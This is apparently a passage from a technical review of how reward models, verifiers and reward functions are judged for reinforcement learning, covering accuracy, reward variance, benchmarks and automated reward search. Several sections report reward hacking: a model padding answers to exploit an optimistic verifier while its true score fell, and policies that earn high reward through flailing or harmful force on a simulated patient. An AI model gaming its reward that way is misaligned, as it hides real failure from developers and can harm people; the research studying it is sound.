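A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem but not whether a reply is tactful or an essay is clear. To train for qualities like these, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

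Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. If there are no ties, an accuracy of a corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 2a − 1, so accuracy measures much the same thing as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Accuracy is also the usual form of the fidelity standard in work on language models, and it suggests the testable prediction that the more accurate of two reward models should train the better language model.

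### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy leaves out something the learner needs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. Their measure of this spread is the reward variance,

Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²].

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, and r̄(x) is the average score for that prompt. Both averages are over the answers the language model itself writes.

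Suppose a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Passable | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly. B ranks the bad answer above the passable one, so its accuracy is 67%. But reward variance is 0.000044 for A and 0.0825 for B. If the language model had a separate weight for each answer, the average update to a weight would be proportional to the answer's probability times the gap between the answer's score and the average score. For the good answer, that product is 0.0014 with A and 0.085 with B, so B pushes the model toward the good answer about 60 times as hard.

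Multiplying A's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage here, so the comparison is fair only if both reward models use the same scale. Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale by dividing each one's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. A reward model can still have low reward variance after this step if its scores differ mostly from prompt to prompt. For example, it might score every answer to an easy question high and every answer to a hard one low, and training on those scores would do little to make the language model favor one answer to a question over another.

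### What the theorems say

Razin and colleagues first prove that low variance makes learning slow. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. The time until the average reward rises by a given amount is at least

C / V^(1/3).

C depends on the size of the rise, the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores. With C fixed, reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. Earlier work showed that the gradient vanishes when the variance is low. The new proof shows that the gradient also grows slowly, so training cannot quickly leave the flat region. The bound gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

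They then prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily slowly while a very inaccurate one trains it fast. The accurate one puts all its scores between 0 and 1/T, in the right order. The variance of its scores is then at most 1/T², and the training time grows at least in proportion to T. The inaccurate one gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and much lower scores to all the others, which it ranks in reverse order. With n possible answers, it correctly ranks only the n − 1 pairs that include the good answer, out of n(n − 1)/2, so its accuracy is 2/n, or 0.2% with 1,000 answers. Yet the training time is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the good answer's starting probability.

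In this result, the inaccurate reward model still gets the most important comparison right, because it ranks a good answer first. The accurate one could be the true reward, shifted and divided by a large number. Its STARC distance from the true reward would then be zero, and with the exact gradients that the theorem assumes, a higher learning rate would compensate for the smaller rewards. In practice, learners estimate gradients from a few samples, and scaling up the rewards also scales up the noise. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling the rewards didn't change their results.

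A third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the starting language model. Suppose two reward models each give 1 to a different good answer and −1 to everything else. A language model that already writes the first answer fairly often trains quickly with the reward model that rewards that answer. With the other reward model, training can take arbitrarily long, because the language model almost never writes the rewarded answer. The result is reversed for a language model that writes the second answer fairly often and the first almost never. The theorem holds even if both language models start with the same average true reward. Like the previous theorem, it assumes a separate weight for each answer, exact gradients and very small updates.

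### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Because human ratings are expensive, they used scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of answers. Each model had a different mix of pairs from Pythia itself and pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers by other models. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half the prompts, so it still ranked the answers to each prompt perfectly.

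| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from Pythia | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from Pythia | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No pairs from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
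| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained Pythia on each reward with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

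The negative correlation for accuracy on Pythia's answers is largely due to the compressed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy on Pythia's answers and reward variance rank the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered. Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers ranks them in almost the reverse order. A developer who chose among these five using a benchmark of other models' answers would have picked the one with the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on Pythia's answers.

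For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, the gains from learned reward models level off sooner and can turn into losses, as a later section discusses. Training on more accurate reward models also produced the same gain in true reward with less drift from the starting model.

A second experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models, and the best reward model varied with the language model. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with every language model and produced the largest rise in its own scores. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. High variance speeds up training toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so it helps only if those scores are roughly right.

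Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n sampling, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

### Errors that harm, do nothing or help

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies errors by their effect on training.

Some of a reward model's errors are harmless. If an answer scores below the language model's current average, training makes it less likely, so it usually doesn't matter whether the score is slightly or far too low, unless the answer is actually the best one. An error on an answer that the language model almost never writes also has little effect.

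An error in the reward model can help when the language model writes mediocre answers much more often than excellent ones. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest, and their starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.79. The average reward is −0.62. The push on each answer is its probability times its advantage over this average, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer therefore becomes more common, and the best answer becomes rarer. Once the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the best answer gets little push because it is rare and its advantage is only about 0.2.

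Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, the push on the best answer is 0.020, and the push on the mediocre one is slightly negative. The model moves straight toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes that the answers share no features. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning one can help with the other, so the mediocre answer need not delay training.

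By the same reasoning, an error in the reward model can do harm even if no bad answer scores highest. If a common bad answer gets a middling score, the language model can get stuck on it. The more familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one.

Shang and colleagues used this classification to modify accuracy so that it doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answers all score below the language model's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative, so the theory describes a real effect but doesn't explain most of the differences between reward models.

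They also tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting its response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while a reward given only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both constraints with partial credit but not with the stricter reward. Similarly, in Tan's verifier experiments, a small reward for compiling drew the model toward empty programs.

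### Benchmark scores and training results

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) directly compared selection with training in *RewardBench 2*. In most categories, their benchmark asks a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then measured how well each of 113 reward models selected the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model on standard tests. The correlation between benchmark score and test performance was 0.87.

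Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, a language model that began with an average test score of 54.1. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained it about equally well, to around 60. This held only if the reward model came from the same line of models as Tulu and had trained on similar prompts. Otherwise results dropped sharply, even for some of the top-scoring reward models. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct were a poor match, although Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu share the same base model. Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient, and they advise developers to copy the recipe for a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

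In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy may not show why a judge ranks answers correctly. They studied judges that are language models and explain which of two answers is better before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, the accuracy of two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

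The judges differed in how often they reached a correct verdict for a bad reason. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because it has a bulleted list. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that favors lists can score well on a benchmark where good answers happen to have them, but training on its verdicts encourages lists whether or not the answers improve.

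Across the judges tested, the correlation between accuracy and the trained model's performance was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the benchmark. It rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if the judge's reason was also sound. These figures come from a handful of judges, mostly versions of Qwen3. A single model, Gemini 3 Pro, both supplied the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reason matched. The correlations for accuracy are also low partly because accuracy varied so little between judges, from about 73% to 76% on HelpSteer3.

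A further experiment supports their explanation. Lai and colleagues trained two judges with 14 billion parameters, rewarding one for correct verdicts and the other only for correct verdicts with sound reasons. The models trained with these judges averaged 59.4 and 61.7 respectively on eight tests, up from 53.9 before training.

### Cheap verifiers and exploitable ones

Two later studies seem to disagree about how much errors matter. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a response should or should not do. A language model acting as verifier checked each item, and the weighted total was the reward. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as reference judges of both the verifiers' accuracy and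 the trained models' answers.

Agreement with these judges was informative but did not reliably identify the best verifier. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of items the verifier marks as met that really are met) and recall (the share of met items that it marks as met). On difficult medical questions, the verifier Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 and trained one of the best models. Qwen3 8B had about the same F1, but a model trained on its judgments did worse than one without that training. Training on the judgments of LFM2 24B, a weak verifier with an F1 of 0.54, also made the smallest model worse.

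As a verifier, Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models trained with Gemma scored an average of one percentage point below those trained with the best verifier for each test. With a cheaper verifier, the gap was 2.7 points on average but 6.2 on one set of medical questions, where training achieved less than half of the available improvement. The title claims more than these results support. Plesner and colleagues chose the Gemma verifier after seeing how it performed, did not train any model with the expensive judges, and ran no controlled repeats.

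*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A model has to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the relevant features from a list of ten. The true reward is high if the model cites the features that determined the decision and no others. The researchers introduced a different fault into each of several verifiers and trained a four-billion-parameter model with each verifier. The model's true score was 0.73 at the start. Where there were two runs, the table includes both.

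| Fault in the verifier | Pairs ranked wrongly | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Does not penalize irrelevant features | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 50% | 0.71 |

With the verifier that didn't penalize irrelevant features, the model learned to cite almost everything. In one late answer it cited eight features when three determined the decision. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's score on held-out cases reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no signal.

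Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that overrate answers do more harm than those that underrate them, after adjusting for how many pairs they rank wrongly and how many training steps have a signal. The ratio of harm was 2.3 in the main experiment and 3.2 in a second implementation, both with wide margins of error. Without that adjustment, the difference is hard to see, since a verifier that misread at random lowered the true score about as much as one that ignored padding. These two verifiers differed more clearly in how visible the damage was. The random one's own scores fell even further than the true score, which would alert a developer, while the other's scores made training look successful.

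The model also has to be capable of the overrated behavior. In the second implementation, the verifier that ignored padding lowered the true score of a weak starting version of Phi-3.5-mini by only 0.017, which could easily be chance, while a better-prepared version's score fell by 0.087. The verifier lowered the true score in all ten runs of that implementation, but by at most 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

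### What could reconcile the results

The studies measured accuracy on different kinds of answers, compared different ranges of it, and scored the trained models in different ways.

| Study | Answers used to measure accuracy | Accuracy of the rewards compared | Trained model scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, Pythia | The trainee's own and other models' | 59% to 66% on the trainee's own, plus two perfect rewards | The true reward, ArmoRM |
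| Malik and colleagues | Mostly answers by 20 models | 49.8 to 68.5 for the group with similar results | Nine standard tests |
| Lai and colleagues | Existing benchmark pairs | About 73% to 76% on HelpSteer3 | Eight standard tests |
| Plesner and colleagues | A fixed set of answers | F1 from 0.54 to 0.83 on difficult medical questions | Three language models |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Texts written to contain known faults | 50% to 100% | An exact program |

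Accuracy seems most useful for rejecting bad reward models. Malik and colleagues found that very low scores predicted poor training results, and Plesner and colleagues found that their weakest verifier harmed training. Among reward models with similar and reasonable accuracy, other differences matter more.

One such difference is whether a reward model is accurate on the answers it will score during training. This could explain why reward models from another model family did badly in Malik and colleagues' experiments, and it fits the Pythia results. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a benchmark predicts both best-of-n and training results better when it uses the same user-specific criteria as the final evaluation. This is encouraging, but it partly follows from the design, because the benchmark and the final score measure the same thing.

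The learning algorithm also matters. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, so the perfectly accurate reward that trained slowly in the Pythia experiment should lose most of its disadvantage. Razin and colleagues repeated their comparison of public reward models with GRPO, but they did not repeat the Pythia experiment with it.

The cheap-verifier and optimistic-verifier studies are compatible if the pattern of errors matters more than their number. The medical tasks in Plesner and colleagues' study averaged about 12 rubric items each, so unrelated mistakes on different items could partly cancel out. If a verifier consistently rewards padding, however, the model can learn to exploit that error. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a model using a verifier that included a language model, Claude Haiku. This verifier ranked 9% of pairs wrongly and tended to score answers slightly too low,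 but the trained model reached a true score of 0.87, as good as with exact grading. That agrees with the finding that an inexpensive language model can be a good enough verifier.

But Plesner and colleagues' experiments could have missed the kind of exploitation that Arunkumar and colleagues found. The experiments included no dedicated test for it, and language models scored the final answers. If these expensive judges overrate the same things as the cheap verifiers, a model that learned to exploit this would appear to have improved.

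## Choosing a reward by training policies on it and comparing them

Designers can use accuracy, reward variance and reward distance to predict how well a reward will train a policy. With enough computing power, they can instead test this directly by proposing several rewards, training a policy on each and scoring the policies on the task. They then keep the best reward, revise it and repeat the process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, mentions "graduate student descent" as a joking name for this loop.

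Many designers already run the loop by hand, as the eight driving teams that spoke to Knox and colleagues did. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Automating the loop turns the optimal reward problem into a practical procedure, provided the search doesn't have to try every possible reward.

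### From exhaustive search to gradients

Singh, Lewis and Barto could test all their candidates because each was a short table of preset values. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead uses genetic programming, where each candidate is a small program that computes a reward from the state. The search scores each program by how much food an agent trained on it eats, then alters and recombines successful programs to build the next generation.

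On the grid with food and water, an evolved program that used only hunger and thirst beat the best reward from the exhaustive search, which tried only widely spaced values. Programs that could also use the agent's position did slightly better. Niekum also gave some programs up to four irrelevant random numbers as inputs, which slowed progress relatively little. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) presented the approach in a journal paper, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*.

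Exhaustive search and evolution both tackle an optimization with two levels:

η* = arg max_η J(θ(η)), where θ(η) = A(r_η).

Here η stands for the numbers or program that define the reward r_η. The inner level is ordinary training, in which the learner A uses r_η to produce a policy with weights θ(η). The outer level searches for the η whose policy has the highest task score J. Evolutionary search gets only one score from each complete training run. If the reward depends smoothly on η, a gradient method can also estimate which changes to η would raise that score.

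*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) derives such a gradient for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Changing the reward changes the values the planner calculates, which changes the probability of each action and therefore the designer's return. The agent computes the gradient through these steps and uses it to adjust its reward while it acts. In the bird-and-worms world, within 5,000 time steps of a single lifetime, this helped birds that planned too few steps ahead to see the worm. A bird that planned six steps ahead could always see a path to the worm and gained nothing.

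The method could also make up for an inaccurate model. Sorg and colleagues gave some birds a model that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and longest for the birds that planned furthest ahead, but all eventually reached the best possible return.

### One gradient step

Planning agents only need to learn a reward. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn their policy at the same time. Their agent receives the task reward plus a learned bonus r_η, and makes two updates after each batch of experience. The first is an ordinary policy-gradient update on the sum of the two rewards, which moves the policy's weights from θ to θ′. The second changes η to increase the task return alone, using the chain rule:

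dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) · (dθ′/dη).

The factor dθ′/dη measures how the new weights would change if the bonus were slightly larger, and dJ/dθ′ measures how much that change would affect performance on the task.

Take the corridor agent with a single weight for cell 3, which is equally likely to step right or left when θ = 0. Let η be a bonus for stepping right, starting at 0, and let the learning rate be 0.5 as before. The agent steps right, reaches the goal and receives 1 + η. Its new weight is

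θ′ = 0.5 × (1 + η) × 0.5 = 0.25 × (1 + η),

so dθ′/dη is 0.25. At θ′ = 0.25, the agent steps right with probability 0.562. Counting only this one step, its expected task reward is that same probability, which rises by 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246 per unit of weight. The product is 0.06. With an outer learning rate of 1, the bonus for stepping right therefore goes from 0 to 0.06. If the task had rewarded a step left instead, the product would have been negative and the bonus would have become a small penalty.

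This calculation covers only one update, while the optimal reward problem covers the agent's whole lifetime. It also requires some task reward. If the agent never succeeds, the estimate of dJ/dθ′ is zero and the bonus doesn't change, so the method doesn't solve the problem of finding the first success.

Zheng and colleagues tested the learned bonus on 15 Atari games. It raised the score in all of them, and by more than 10% in nine. It also beat a fixed survival bonus in 13 games. The comparison somewhat favors the learned bonus, because its designers tuned two extra settings for each game but tuned the fixed bonus on only two games.

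They also trained simulated robots that received their accumulated task reward only once every 20 steps. The learned bonus helped in four of five tasks. In another experiment, they trained the policy on the bonus alone and used the task reward only to adjust the bonus. Compared with training on both rewards, this gave similar results in three tasks, better results in one and worse results in one. A policy can therefore learn a task from a reward that no one designed by hand, as long as the task reward is used to find it.

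*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses the two levels to guard against bad hints from the designer. Its reward can be a weighted sum of the task reward, a hint and a learned term. If the hint trains the wrong behavior, as the bonus for progress did in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle experiment, the outer level can reduce the hint's weight to zero.

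The outer level could also solve the problem by ignoring every hint, so Gupta and colleagues let it choose the discount factor too and subtract a penalty proportional to that factor from its objective. The penalty favors rewards from which even a short-sighted agent can learn. In the corridor, when the discount factor is near zero, a reward of 1 at the goal is worth almost nothing in cell 0, but the reward shaped by distance still favors a step right.

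### Rewards that a language model writes

A gradient method can tune the numbers in a reward, but somebody has to choose its form. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 choose it. They gave the model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and asked for a reward function in Python. GPT-4 wrote 16 versions, and a learner trained a policy on each. GPT-4 then revised the best version using an automatic summary of how each reward term had changed during training. Each search ran for five rounds, and they ran five searches per task, so a task could involve up to 400 trained policies.

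Ma and colleagues' method produced rewards that matched or beat the ones researchers had written by hand on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. The paper reports that the method "outperforms" experts on 83% of tasks, which is also 24 of 29, so that figure appears to include ties. The learner's settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards, which should have made those rewards harder to beat.

When Ma and colleagues removed the summary of the reward's terms, the average score fell by 28.6% on the tasks where they tested this. Starting the search from a human-designed reward did better than either that reward alone or the ordinary search in every task they tried, even when the human-designed reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

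Other researchers have since changed most parts of the loop. For example, *RDA* (2026) describes a search that needs no task score. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, breaks the instruction into subtasks, visually evaluates the trained policies' behavior, and revises the reward.

### The BIRD benchmark

These methods were hard to compare because their inventors used different language models, simulators and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that implements 14 of them in a common framework. The researchers ran six published methods and two of their own on 21 simulated tasks:

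- ten manipulation tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg
- five movement and balance tasks from MuJoCo
- four tasks from Assistax, in which a robot arm assists a patient
- walking and crawling with a humanoid robot from HumanoidBench

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards without seeing the reference reward that comes with the environment. Every method tested eight candidates in each of five rounds, except CARD, which tested one at a time. Within each group of tasks, all policies trained with the same learning algorithm and settings.

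Rewards for the same task can produce very different results. In one round of a Eureka search, Claude wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and all passed the checks for coding errors. The policy trained on the best one succeeded in 89% of trials, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Some of the gap may be luck, since each reward trained only one policy.

Of the published methods, REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best overall. The differences among the others were mostly too small to separate from chance. The researchers then took 30 design choices from the literature and their own ideas and added them, mostly one at a time, to three of the methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

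- testing the version of a policy that had earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
- summarizing the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

With 30 comparisons, about one choice could appear to help by chance. Many sensible ideas, such as adding advice on reward design to the prompt, made no clear difference.

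Repeated revision also mattered less than the Eureka results suggest. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32. In BIRD, a Eureka search with 16 candidates in total did about as well with one large round as with many small ones on seven of ten manipulation tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three. Varying the number of candidates from round to round made little difference.

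The researchers then improved the RDA method by trying 24 configurations on four manipulation tasks. The result, ERA-U, selects rewards using a vision-language model's ratings of video, while a variant, ERA-S, uses the benchmark's own signal. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and they kept those places when the researchers excluded the development tasks. ERA-U could therefore find rewards that raised the task score even though its search did not use that score.

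### Whether better rewards were closer to the reference

Ma and colleagues found signs that a successful search doesn't move toward the designer's objective, as it should if fidelity explains why some rewards train better policies. Most of GPT-4's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, especially on hard tasks, and a few that trained much better policies correlated negatively. But harmless shaping can also lower the correlation between raw rewards.

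BIRD uses EPIC, which ignores shaping, to measure the distance from the reference reward to the best reward of each round. The measurements cover four methods on 14 tasks, with ten searches per task.

| | Meta-World, 10 tasks | MuJoCo, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the reference | About 0.2 for three methods, 0.3 for one | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
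| Change in average distance over five rounds | Rose slightly, by at most 0.06 | Two methods moved away by 0.06 and 0.08, one stayed level, one moved closer by 0.10 |
| Rank correlation between distance and task score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

On the Meta-World tasks, the distance from the reference reward rose significantly in 10 of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one. The searches produced better policies without approaching the reference reward, and a reward's distance from the reference had almost no correlation with the score of the policy trained on that reward. On individual tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

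This test compares the two standards directly, and its results support judging rewards by the policies they train. But the correlations are weaker evidence against fidelity than they appear, mainly because the reference reward is not the designer's objective. In Meta-World, the task score is the share of attempts that succeed, while the reference reward is a hand-made mixture of terms for reaching, grasping and placing. A reward can therefore differ from the reference and still match what the designer wants.

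Most of the rewards were also fairly close to the reference from the start, though CARD's first rewards on two of the MuJoCo tasks were about as far from it as random ones. An EPIC distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92 between the two rewards once shaping is removed, while a distance of 0.65 corresponds to about 0.16. In Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, where the distances varied far more, policies trained on the distant rewards did perform much worse. Distance may be more useful for rejecting bad rewards than for ranking decent ones, as seems to be true of accuracy for reward models. Claude may also have seen these public benchmarks in its training data, which could partly explain why the rewards started close to the reference.

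Another limit is that the researchers measured distance only on the transitions of a competent policy. A beginner's transitions are mostly different, and the Mirage reward showed how misleading an expert's can be. The researchers also measured only the best reward of each round. Comparing all eight, including those like the button reward that trained a useless policy, would have covered a wider range of both distances and scores.

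### High scores from unnatural movement

Two BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each. They judged whether the policy completed the task and, in most cases, how natural its behavior was, meaning how closely it matched how they expected the task to be done. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

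| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The humanoid robots flailed, and raters found the movement unnatural in all nine clips, out of 67, that earned more than 75% of the reference reward. To find out whether the learning algorithm or the reference reward was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. For these tasks, a generated reward could match the reference perfectly and still encourage behavior that isn't walking.

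A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on its reference reward, but at one point it pressed the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

Watching the video would not necessarily have revealed the problem. The human raters scored the Assistax policies higher than the benchmark did, partly because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. For poor policies, a vision-language model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human ratings were. But for high-scoring policies its average error was about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for people, so it is least reliable when a search has to choose between good policies.

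The study had only two raters, both authors, whose scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. But the backward hopping and the 3 kilonewtons of force don't depend on subtle judgments of taste.

Written comments from people can correct some of these faults. When Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments on how a humanoid was running, the humanoid learned to run a little slower but more steadily. A large majority of 20 people preferred it to the humanoid trained on the highest-scoring reward.

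### The cost of a search

A typical BIRD search trains 5 × 8 = 40 policies for a million steps each, or 40 million steps in all. In Assistax, each policy trains for 20 million steps, so a search takes 800 million. The researchers repeated each Meta-World search ten times to average out luck, so evaluating one method on one task took 400 million steps. A search averaged about five hours on eight processor cores in Meta-World and about a day on one high-end graphics processor in HumanoidBench.

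Much of this work does not help find a better reward. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) examined 684 rewards from a search on seven tasks for robot hands in *Beyond Scripted Search* and found that 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their method gives a language-model agent the full record of the search, including failures, and lets it decide what to read. With the same number of candidates, its average success rate on ten such tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the methods they compared it with.

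Checking a reward without training can take far less time and data. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five rewards on a simple task in which a point moves along a line. A quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards would have taken an estimated 14,745 seconds (more than four hours), almost 900 times as long. A more precise version of EPIC took 6,738 seconds, which saved only about half the time. BIRD's distance measurements used 1,024 transitions per comparison, about a thousandth of the steps needed to train one policy.

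These figures don't account for what the designer must already have. EPIC needs a trusted reward to compare with and a varied set of transitions. The BIRD researchers got their transitions from policies that could already do the tasks, and for MuJoCo they first had to train those policies on the reference reward. Searching for a reward by training policies requires only some way to rank the resulting policies.

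A designer can also screen rewards with checks that take little compute before training full policies. *EvoNav* (2026) describes a search for robot navigation rewards that screens candidates first with analytical rules and then with small stand-in models, and trains full policies only on the candidates that pass. CARD rejects a reward before training if the reward scores failed attempts above successful ones. Such checks don't reduce training if every candidate passes. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers tested whether each new reward gave an expert a higher score than a policy that moved at random. The test rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers dropped it.

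## How the verdict changes with the learning algorithm, the training budget and the strength of optimization

A search that tests candidate rewards by training policies on them finds a reward that suits the learner it used, and another learner might rank the same rewards differently. There are already signs of this. The best reward for the bird depended on how far ahead it could plan, and the best reward model depended on the starting language model. If such dependence is common, the claim that a reward is good is incomplete unless it specifies the learner.

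### The same rewards with different learners

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They used Hungry Thirsty, a version of the food-and-water grid from Singh, Lewis and Barto's first experiment. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number could take nine values from −1 to 1. After leaving out rewards that obviously favor staying at the water, they had 5,196 candidates.

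They trained a Q-learner ten times on each candidate reward, ranked the candidates by the score the agents collected during training, then changed one setting and repeated the process. They also compared four algorithms (Q-learning, PPO, the actor-critic method A2C, and DDQN, a variant of the deep Q-network) on a smaller set of 107 rewards written by practitioners. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings, where 0 means they are unrelated.

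| Learners compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning with discounts of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning with discounts of 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning with learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
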